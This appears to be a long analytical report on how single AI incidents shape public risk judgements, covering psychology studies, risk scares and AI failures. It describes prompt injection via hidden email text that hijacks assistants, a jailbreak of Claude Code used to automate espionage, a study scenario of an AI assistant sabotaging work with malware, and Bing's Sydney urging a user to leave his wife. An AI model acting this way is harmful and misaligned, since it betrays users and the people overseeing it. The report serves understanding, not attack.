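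Bitcoin's owners had reason to worry because its signatures depend on elliptic curves, a type of mathematics. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, inferred from the wording of the NSA notice that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that Cloudflare had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that the problem affected elliptic curves and RSA, another widely used method. Valsorda was guessing and Prince's company sells security services, but the government and the two AI companies would not say which methods were affected. Selling an asset that may depend on a weakened method is a sensible precaution, so a falling price doesn't show that the method has failed.

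The government's handling probably made matters worse. The Rupture Brief reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's two messages, and Caputo and colleagues reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The messages are compatible because, as the NSA pointed out, adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. Information that must stay secret for decades can therefore be in serious danger even if bank accounts are safe. But officials did not explain how the messages fit together, and by December 5 one was assuring Axios that people didn't need to hoard food.

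There is good reason to read the discovery as a sign of more to come. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technical officer, called it new and valid. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third group could plausibly do the same. The companies made this point themselves, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs".

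The joint statement was open about a problem, like the candy-bar recall that the Oregon students had taken as a sign of good management. Even so, bitcoin lost its 3 percent gain by mid-afternoon. A recall notice names the affected product, but bitcoin's owners still didn't know whether bitcoin was affected.

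## How memorable cases change estimates of risk

Besides judging what a single event reveals (its signal value), people estimate how often such events happen, usually without statistics, by relying on what they can remember. Psychologists have studied this habit for half a century, mostly with lists of names, letters of the alphabet and causes of death rather than AI.

### The availability heuristic

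People who use the availability heuristic judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) introduced the idea with ten studies. In one, Stanford students heard one of four recorded lists of 39 well-known people. Two lists had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women, and the other two had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor counted as very famous, and William Fulbright and Lana Turner as less famous.

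One group of students wrote down every name they could recall from a list of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. On average they remembered 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the others. A second group had to say whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of the 99 students wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Because the true difference was only one name, the experiment shows that a close judgement tends to err towards the more memorable group, but not that memory produces large errors.

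The heuristic usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example memorable. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who have just seen a car overturned by the roadside briefly think an accident more likely, but they offered this as a familiar experience and did not test it. They also noted that people can underestimate risk, quoting a study in which people who managed land on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the largest loss worth worrying about. By the same logic, someone who has never heard of a prompt injection attack may underestimate the risk of one.

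The basic finding has held up in at least one large replication. In another of the 1973 studies, participants judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often in first or third place in English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of 152 participants chose first place for most of them, because words are easier to think of by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, reports that a 2016 project repeated the letter study with about 2,900 participants. Their average answer was half a standard deviation from neutral, in the same wrong direction.

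### Does the feeling of ease matter by itself?

The famous-names experiment left open why the students got it wrong. They may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, or they may have recalled more of those names and judged from that sample. The second explanation would be much less interesting, since people have to judge from what they remember.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) tried to separate the two explanations in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked 40 female students at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 when they had behaved unassertively. Most people can recall eight or nine such occasions fairly easily but struggle after ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness out of 10.

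Students who described 6 assertive acts rated their own assertiveness 6.3 on average, while those who described 12 rated it 5.2. The second group had twice as many examples of being assertive, but apparently took the difficulty of finding them as a sign that they weren't. The pattern reversed for students who described unassertive acts, with average ratings of 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. With so few students, the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students met it.

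In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 later experiments of this kind and found a medium-sized effect. They estimated that correcting for journals' preference for positive results could shrink it by up to a third, and that the feeling of ease accounted for only about a third to a half of the total effect.

Even that estimate may be too high. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a Replication Index blog post that reanalyses the same data, found that seven results with fewer than ten participants each had pulled the estimate up. Giving larger studies more weight brought the corrected effect down to almost zero. The blogger then collected the main test from each of 128 published studies. Of these, 83 percent were statistically significant, but a model of the results suggested that only about 8 percent would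 have been if researchers had published every test they ran.

Two large replications support the blog post, which could not settle a large literature by itself. One used a national sample of 1,323 people and, according to Replication Index, was the only one of the project's 12 replications to fail. In a 2021 article, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer reported repeating the assertiveness study with 661 people and running three experiments on eyewitnesses' confidence. The longer task felt harder in three of the four studies, as expected, but participants' judgements didn't change in any of them. These results deserve more weight than the small original studies.

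The two explanations lead to different predictions about how people judge AI risks. If ease of recall matters by itself, a person asked to name ten deepfake frauds might end up less worried than a person asked to name two, because almost everybody would run out of examples. If only the recalled examples matter, the longer list should be more alarming. Replication Index suggests that ease may still affect judgments about things people know little about beforehand, such as how expensive a shop is, but not things they hold a firm view on, such as their own character. Most people know little about attacks on AI systems, so ease may affect how they judge that risk. On either explanation, a memorable incident affects estimates of risk more than a forgettable one.

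### From lists of names to real hazards

People make similar mistakes about causes of death. *Availability*, an essay on the availability heuristic from the site Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and others. Participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide.

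An obvious explanation is that people talk about murders more than suicides. Combs and Slovic found a link between newspaper coverage and people's estimates of how common different causes of death are, which fits this explanation. But editors and readers may both find murder more interesting than a stroke, in which case coverage would match people's beliefs without causing them.

None of these studies covered AI, so applying their findings to AI incidents is an extrapolation. The surveys by Brauner and colleagues and by Li and colleagues measured how people rate AI risks, but neither compared people who had just read about a real incident with people who hadn't. Other experiments concern algorithmic transference, people's tendency to generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people. These experiments involve AI, but they test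 which systems people blame rather than how common people think failures are.

Researchers could easily test the claim that the Arup theft made people overestimate deepfake fraud. They could give a random half of their participants a news story about the theft, then ask everyone how many of the next million business video calls will involve a fake executive. Without such results, the claim is an extrapolation from experiments in which people judged lists of names and the position of the letter K in words.

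Even this experiment could show only that the story changed people's estimates, not that it made them wrong. Lichtenstein's group could compare people's answers with death records, but nobody has a comparable record of fake video calls. People who raised their estimate after reading about Arup might therefore have been correcting one that was too low.

### How a belief feeds on itself

Most people learn about risks from each other. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argue that this can turn a poorly supported claim into a widely held belief. They call the process an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because more and more people voice it.

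Suppose a resident says a nearby waste dump is causing cancer. A second resident, who knows nothing about toxic chemicals, believes it because the first seems sure. A third would have dismissed the idea, but accepts it because two neighbours already do. By the time a fifth person hears the claim, four people appear to support it, although three of them only followed the first. It is reasonable for people without information to rely on others, but it is a mistake to count borrowed opinions as independent ones.

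Concern for reputation makes alarm worse. A resident who doubts a reported danger to children agrees in public, because doubting it looks callous. The next resident can't tell that the agreement was insincere and counts it as one more opinion. Open skepticism gets rarer, and skeptics have to justify themselves at length while people who share the alarm don't. Eventually people hear so few reasons for calm that they stop thinking of any.

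Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start such a process availability entrepreneurs. They pick a striking case, give journalists selected material and link the new danger to an old one with a phrase like "another Three Mile Island". They may be activists, officials or businesses, and most of them believe what they say. The cascades they start can do good by overcoming public apathy about a real problem. In the Arup story, Signicat, which sells identity checks, was in a position to act as an availability entrepreneur when it issued the statistic that Barr repeated in a speech about bank security.

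A cascade requires people who differ in how easily they become alarmed. If millions of people see the same plane crash and independently become afraid of flying, their shared reaction isn't a cascade. The theory is hard to test because news coverage and poll results look much the same whether people reacted independently or influenced each other. To prove that concern for reputation played a part, a researcher would also need to know what people privately thought, for instance from anonymous surveys taken alongside their public statements.

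### Love Canal

The main example in Kuran and Sunstein is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway at Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses followed. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding in early 1978 but reported that the carcinogens posed no threat.

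Lois Gibbs, who lived in the area, read frightening newspaper stories that June. She went door to door with a petition, became president of the homeowners' association and later appeared on national television. She wrote that she and other residents once took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol partly to stay in the news. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked 25 pregnant women and small children to move out temporarily. This precaution prompted Gibbs to ask, reasonably, what a dump that could hurt them would do to everybody else.

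The state, whose governor was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Two alarming studies then reached the public, one through Congress in 1979 and the other through a 1980 leak before the EPA had finished reviewing it. Other scientists later discredited both. In May 1980 residents took two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

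Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, with $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had set aside $13.6 billion. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the Love Canal story broke, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. In 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems.

Kuran and Sunstein write that, despite the alarm over Love Canal, nobody has proved that it ever posed a significant risk. The state health department's follow-up studies found no abnormal trends among residents, and in 1982 the EPA took 6,000 samples and reported no evidence of contamination.

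Their case for calling it a delusion is weaker than it looks. The 1982 result is hard to reconcile with the carcinogens that the EPA had confirmed in basements four years earlier. About 940 families are also too few for a health study to detect a modest rise in a rare cancer. They have little evidence about what officials privately believed, although they write that people were "plainly" falsifying their views. They do establish that the alarm kept growing after scientists had begun to question it, and that the corrections had little effect.

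### Alar

Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer. About 1 percent of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, had preliminary results from tests on rats and mice, in which high doses of UDMH caused extra tumours but moderate doses of Alar did not. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated from these results that Alar would give cancer to between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, or about 1 in 4,200 of those exposed to it.

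The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. The NRDC had planned for the message to be repeated across so many outlets that Americans couldn't avoid it. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to take apple juice to a toxic waste dump. The EPA put the risk at 1 in 111,000, but sales had already collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year.

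Kuran and Sunstein treat the Alar scare as an overreaction. The EPA later lowered its estimate of Alar's cancer risk again, to 1 in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Higher apple prices may also have harmed children's health by leading them to eat less fruit.

Others disagree. David Rall and Philip Landrigan wrote in the Washington Post in 1998 that the Alar episode "was based on solid science", a view that Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote. The apple growers sued over the *60 Minutes* broadcast and lost because they couldn't prove its statements false. The loss doesn't show that the statements were true, but it means the science had not settled the question.

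If high-dose results in rodents don't apply to children exposed to low doses, the UN panel was right and the public panicked over nothing. If they do, the EPA's last estimate is the better guide, and it implies roughly 80 to 100 cancers among the children covered by the NRDC's estimate. Kuran and Sunstein themselves call that risk "nontrivial". A parent could reasonably decide that keeping apples on the tree longer didn't justify it, and still have been badly misled by a figure 60 times as high. The decision to stop using Alar may have been sound even though the beliefs that drove it were exaggerated. Kuran and Sunstein would have preferred to reach that decision without the panic, and proposed safeguards such as peer review to shield officials from it.

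### When one incident should change an estimate

Single incidents can still be evidence about risk. The more surprising a report of one would be if the risk were low, the more it should change an estimate.

Suppose that a chatbot fails dangerously either once in a million sessions or once in 10 million. An observer thinks the two rates equally likely and knows that any failure will make the news. After 10 million sessions, the observer hears of a failure. The higher rate would produce about ten failures on average in that many sessions, so the chance of at least one is almost 100 percent. The lower rate would produce one on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. By Bayes' rule, the news raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to 1 / (1 + 0.63), or about 61 percent.

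| Sessions so far | Chance of a report at the higher rate | Chance of a report at the lower rate | Probability of the higher rate after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 10% | 87% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 63% | 61% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | over 99.99% | 50% |

After 100 million sessions, the report is almost no help in telling the two rates apart, because somebody would have had a dangerous failure by then at either rate. The news story could be identical in all three rows, so a reader who reacts to how vivid it is, without asking how many sessions came before it, will react equally to each.

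The observer could learn far more by counting failures. If every failure makes the news and only one has been reported in 10 million sessions, the higher rate, about one failure per million sessions, has a probability of only about 0.1 percent, because it should have produced around ten. The single report should therefore be reassuring. In practice, reporting is far from complete and journalists prefer dramatic cases, so a reader usually knows only that at least one failure has happened.

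A single case can justify a large change in belief when people had thought the event impossible. If an observer is 95 percent sure that a certain attack can't work, one confirmed success proves that it can, however many attempts failed before it.

How much a single report should change a belief depends on how well it has been confirmed. Suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of working and would certainly make the news if it did. If there is a 1 percent chance of a false report when the attack doesn't work, a report raises the probability that it works to about 84 percent. If the chance of a false report is 10 percent, the probability rises only to about 34 percent. When a claim would overturn a firm belief, checking the facts of the one case is worth more than collecting further headlines about it.

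The Arup theft, the first of its kind that Hong Kong police had seen, showed that a prerecorded fake video conference could deceive an employee, but it did not show how often such a fake would succeed.

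## How one system's failure is counted against all AI

The Arup thieves used a fake video call, not a chatbot, so someone who trusted chatbots less after reading about the theft would be blaming systems that had no part in it. Psychologists have begun to measure how readily people hold one AI system's failure against others. Their experiments mostly concern welfare offices and workplace assistants, so they provide only indirect evidence about security incidents.

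### Losing trust in the system that erred

Older research looks at how people judge a single system. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) define "algorithm aversion" as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers over algorithms, even though algorithms generally do better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied forecasts such as how well an applicant will do in a degree course, which a statistical model can make from past students' records. They found that after seeing errors, people gave up on the algorithm more readily than on a human forecaster, even when the algorithm did better.

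Errors also make people less willing to use current AI tools. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 577 people to produce diagrams with generative AI and planted errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of its output. Participants who saw more errors used the AI less. Relying less on a tool that is wrong half the time is sensible, so this doesn't show aversion in Dietvorst's sense.

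People may revise their beliefs about an AI too little after seeing it succeed or fail. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy on each task, so they could calculate how far a perfect reasoner would revise an estimate of that accuracy after each result. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far. Their estimates also partly carried over between tasks. Someone who rated the AI 10 points more accurate at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

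Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would judge a system afresh on each task. That seems too strict. If a system's skill at one task predicts its skill at another even slightly, a rational user would carry over some of their judgement, and how much depends on how strongly the two skills are related. The same reasoning applies when people carry a judgement from one system to another.

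### Thirteen studies of algorithmic transference

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, compared how far people generalise from one algorithm's failure and from one person's. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total.

The first study used a real news story. Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care a week until the state recalculated her allowance and cut it to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, as one really had, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Other studies followed the same pattern with different failures.

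| Failure in the story | Participants | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits in Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments in Britain | 300 Americans, matched to the population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud accusations in Michigan | 202 people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
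| Unemployment benefits in Michigan | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family benefits in Michigan | 201 parents and expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Police monitoring of child abuse in Pennsylvania | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

A gap of 0.35 standard deviations is modest. If one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the algorithm version would give the higher rating about 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. For the police study, the figure is about 76 percent. Technology workers showed the same gap as everyone else. In the study of 502 people, scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge didn't predict who generalised more.

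In a further study of 400 people, discomfort with new technology did predict the gap, which appeared only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort. The average score was 3.41, so this group included many people, but the result suggests that a news story about a failed system mainly confirms the worries of people who were already uneasy.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans. In the study of 502 people, participants rated the algorithms that do such work as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than the people who do it (4.46). In a statistical model, this difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap between the ratings. However, participants answered the similarity questions after judging the second algorithm, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

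A better test varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. They gave the second algorithm an average rating of 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who were not told this, and their rating was no longer reliably different from the rating for a person. But the text told participants outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

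Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants who imagined Ohio using an algorithm for a first calculation, with a person making the final decision, rated a mistake at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone and 4.60 for a person. This result is probably weaker evidence about transference than the researchers suggest, because participants could have thought Michigan's failure was just as informative about Ohio's algorithm and expected the person to catch the errors.

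### What the comparison leaves out

Most of these studies had no control group that didn't read about a failure. This is a serious gap because participants may already have expected algorithms to get benefits wrong more often than caseworkers do, in which case the ratings would differ even if nobody had learned anything from the story. In some studies, the researchers told everyone that between 35 and 40 percent of benefits calculations are inaccurate, but participants couldn't tell from that figure whether algorithms and people are equally accurate.

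In the experiment on differences between contractors, telling people that algorithms vary gave them little reason to think algorithms are more accurate overall, but it did give them a reason to ignore Michigan when judging Arkansas. The 0.64-point drop, from 5.28 to 4.64, is therefore a rough estimate of how much the Michigan story had contributed, and it is most of the 0.89-point gap between algorithm and person in that study.

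The practical consequences are less clear. In three studies, people who read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for a public service if an algorithm would handle it. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to transference, but in their models the expected chance of an error accounted for only about a quarter of the difference in two studies and 30 percent in the third. Much of the rest could be ordinary algorithm aversion, which would exist without any incident.

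Another of their studies is more relevant to deepfakes. Participants read that an algorithm, a person or a company had miscalculated benefits, and judged whether another of the same kind would do so too. The ratings were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another company. Participants also assumed that people had made the company's decisions. If people generalize less from a failure when a human is to blame, deepfake fraud should damage trust in other AI systems less than an algorithm's own error does, because fraud always involves a criminal. This is a guess, since no participants in these studies read about fraud.

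### An assistant that installs malicious software

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested a scenario closer to a security incident and included the missing control group. It studied moral spillover, in which people's moral judgement of one individual changes their judgement of others. Participants read about an office assistant whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. The damage disrupts colleagues' work, and managers scold many of them for poor performance. In the control version, the assistant follows standard procedure to download specialised software and nothing goes wrong.

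The first experiment (720 people) described the assistant as either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely that assistant and assistants of its kind in general were to do various immoral things. The sabotage made people think worse of both kinds of assistant in general, raising the rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The increase was larger for chatbots, but the difference could be due to chance.

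In the second experiment (684 people) the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans instead of assistants only.

| Whom participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal, described as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| Ezal, described as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Reading about one AI's sabotage made participants think worse of all AIs, while reading about one human's sabotage barely changed their view of humanity. The "double standard" of the title is this difference in how much weight people give to one case. But participants judged the AI Ezal less harshly than the human Ezal who had done the same thing. Even after reading about the sabotage, they still thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

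Manoli and colleagues write that participants in the first experiment, by contrast, judged the chatbot more harshly than the human. But in the averages they report, the rating for the chatbot itself rose from 2.63 to 4.53, while the rating for the human assistant rose further, from 2.67 to 5.30. By those figures, participants judged the human more harshly in both experiments.

It is not surprising that one human's behaviour didn't affect views of humans in general. As with train wrecks and reactor accidents, a single case tells people more about something unfamiliar, and few participants can have had much experience of AIs behaving well or badly. "Humans in general" is also a very varied category. The researchers changed three things between the experiments (the name, the breadth of the groups, and having everyone rate both humans and AIs), so they can't say which change stopped the human's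 behaviour from affecting views of the wider group.

### Replications and their limits

Other researchers have found similar effects. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in different settings, and in each one people generalised an AI's error more broadly than a comparable human error. The paper's explanation is different: people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes. This fits earlier work, cited by Longoni and colleagues, in which people did not turn away from an algorithm after an error if it could learn. But an inability to learn explains only why people would expect the same system to fail again. To expect a different system to fail, they must also think that the two share the fault, so this explanation seems to need something like the earlier one.

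In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had people use several algorithms on different tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, one algorithm's poor performance made participants less willing to use the other, unrelated algorithms. In the Harvard Business Review article *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, De Freitas (2025) warns companies that customers lose trust in other AI systems after one fails, and that they blame a company more if it has overstated what its AI can do.

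These studies share some weaknesses as evidence about real incidents:

- Most participants read a few paragraphs and answered within minutes. Manoli and colleagues list a follow-up weeks or months later as work still to do, and none of these experiments shows that the change of opinion lasts.
- Nearly all the participants whose origin is known were Americans on paid survey sites, and several of the transference studies paid 35 cents.
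- The stories stood alone. A newspaper reader meets an incident among other coverage of AI, including stories about systems that work.
- Stories about a person sometimes read oddly. One began with a "poorly trained Universal Credit person" who forces people into hunger, which some readers may not have taken seriously.
- Manoli and colleagues dropped 139 and then 182 of the 866 people they had recruited for each experiment, because they gave incomplete answers or failed checks such as whether the assistant was human. The rest were probably more careful than ordinary readers.

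The direction of the effect is fairly well established. Its size after a real jailbreak or deepfake fraud is unknown.

### When a fault belongs to a whole class

Longoni and colleagues' experiments show that people generalise more about algorithms than about people. They can't show that people generalise too much about algorithms, as "overgeneralize" in the paper's subtitle implies, because people may instead generalise too little about other people. For example, two caseworkers who learned the same wrong rule will make the same mistakes, so an error by one can be evidence about the other.

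How much one system's failure should count against another depends on the chance that they share the same fault. Suppose benefits systems typically get 40 percent of cases wrong, and one state's system gets 80 percent wrong. If there is a 10 percent chance that another state's system has the same fault, its expected error rate rises to 44 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected rate rises to 60 percent. Longoni and colleagues point out that American agencies either hire various contractors or build their own systems, so a shared fault is unlikely. But participants' ratings on a 7-point scale can't be converted into error rates, so we can't tell whether their answers were closer to 44 or 60 percent.

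For AI security incidents, the useful question is where the cause lies.

| Where the cause lies | Example | Which other systems share it |
|---|---|---|
| One agency's own software | The Arkansas care algorithm | Only those running the same software |
| One developer's safeguards | A jailbreak of a chatbot | Products built on the same model with the same safeguards, and others if a test shows that it works on them |
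| How language models process text | Prompt injection | Any product in which a language model reads material from outsiders |
| A criminal's use of software that worked | The Arup deepfake | None, because the software didn't fail, though other tools may make equally good fakes |

Products with different names can share a model, so a fault in one may exist in all of them. Faults can also spread through training. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes how a model trained on another's output can pick up its traits, even from data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud, one of the researchers, said this happens only if both models derive from the same base model. A hidden flaw in one model is therefore more reason to worry about models that share its base than about models that don't.

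Separately built language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* reports similar findings from researchers in Tübingen, Hyderabad and Stanford, who used a measure that adjusts for the models' accuracy. Some of the overlap may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and these would tempt people too. Even so, the public's impression that AI systems are all alike is closer to the truth for today's leading chatbots than for the benefits software in the experiments.

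Prompt injection is the clearest case of a fault shared by a whole class of systems. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent it. He compares a language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing powers the attacker doesn't have. The Record reports that the fixes for this problem in conventional software don't carry over to language models, and that one proposed solution would, as its author admits, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes David C as saying that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

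CyberScoop reports that some AI companies and independent researchers have said prompt injections and jailbreaks may never be fully solved. Companies have reason not to admit this about their own products, which makes the admission more credible, but calling the weakness universal also lets each company avoid explaining its own record. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

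That August, OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the most serious risk to applications built on language models, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that there had been few incidents. The ranking is consistent with the small number of incidents because it can rest on how the models work, which researchers can examine without waiting for attacks. Someone who hears about one hijacked assistant and concludes that every assistant reading outside text is exposed is therefore right, even though a single incident is thin evidence for that conclusion.

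The same person would be wrong to extend the conclusion to all AI. A formula that calculates care hours from a fixed set of numbers can't be manipulated by instructions planted in a document, because it doesn't take instructions from documents. Even among language models, the danger depends on what each one can do. Hidden text in an email can make an assistant that only writes summaries produce a false one. If the assistant can also send messages and make payments, the same text could cost the user money.

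## How the same incident supports different accounts of AI

How much one system's failure should count against others depends on where the cause lies, and most incidents have more than one cause. A frame is a way of telling a story that selects a cause, a culprit and a remedy, and several frames can fit the same facts. A writer can present the Arup theft as a deepfake problem by focusing on the fake colleagues, or as a problem of weak payment controls by focusing on the 15 transfers. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, point out that journalists can shape opinion most easily on new subjects, because readers know too little to question the choice of frame.

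### Tay and Sydney

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, while critics blamed Microsoft for exposing such a system to anybody who wanted to provoke it. The simpler account that lasted was that an AI had turned racist after a day on the internet. That account left out that some of the worst posts came from users asking Tay to repeat what they typed, which didn't involve Tay learning anything from them.

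In February 2023 Microsoft let testers try a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the project. Writers soon compared it with Tay, although nobody had organised an attack this time. Microsoft said that long conversations confused the model, and within days it limited their length. Many readers instead remembered a machine with wishes of its own, though a model trained on human writing can produce a declaration of love without wanting anything.

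The labels given to Tay and Sydney lasted longer than the behaviour they described. Both chatbots caused harm only through what they wrote, but by 2025 developers were selling assistants that could also take actions. A person who still pictures an AI failure as a rude or lovesick chatbot is likely to underestimate the danger from these assistants.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a version of its model Claude that writes and runs software. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken the model and used it against roughly 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a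 small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign. It called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking.

Security researchers complained that they couldn't check any of this. A company that reports an attack usually publishes indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let others look for the same attackers on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had included such indicators a month earlier in a report on another group it suspected of using AI. The Stack also quoted a consultant who summed up Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that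 Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt".

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said in a statement to two House subcommittees on December 17 that the company had taken steps to share indicators with partners, including other AI developers (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026, hearing transcript). The public still can't examine those indicators, so it has only Anthropic's word for who the attackers were and how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

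The academics in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about how much the AI had done alone. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90 percent figure and described a "hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but found the AI's coordination of them alarming.

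Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic's percentage is a share of tasks and doesn't reflect how important each task was. The 10 to 20 percent left to people included choosing the targets and approving each new stage. If a "campaign" means the attack on one target, four to six interventions for each of 30 targets make 120 to 180 human decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of "substantial" intervention. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, human spies directed the attack and automated a great deal of its routine work. That is a serious development, but a smaller one than a machine attacking on its own.

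### Five accounts of the campaign

People who regard AI as an unreliable product can point out that Claude made up login details and reported public information as stolen secrets. Graham testified that such errors were frequent and that the operators had to check Claude's results. Legitimate customers would face the same problem. But spies can tolerate failures that an accountant can't. A handful of successes in 30 attempts may be worthwhile for them if, as Anthropic provisionally estimated, one person with Claude could do the work of a team of ten.

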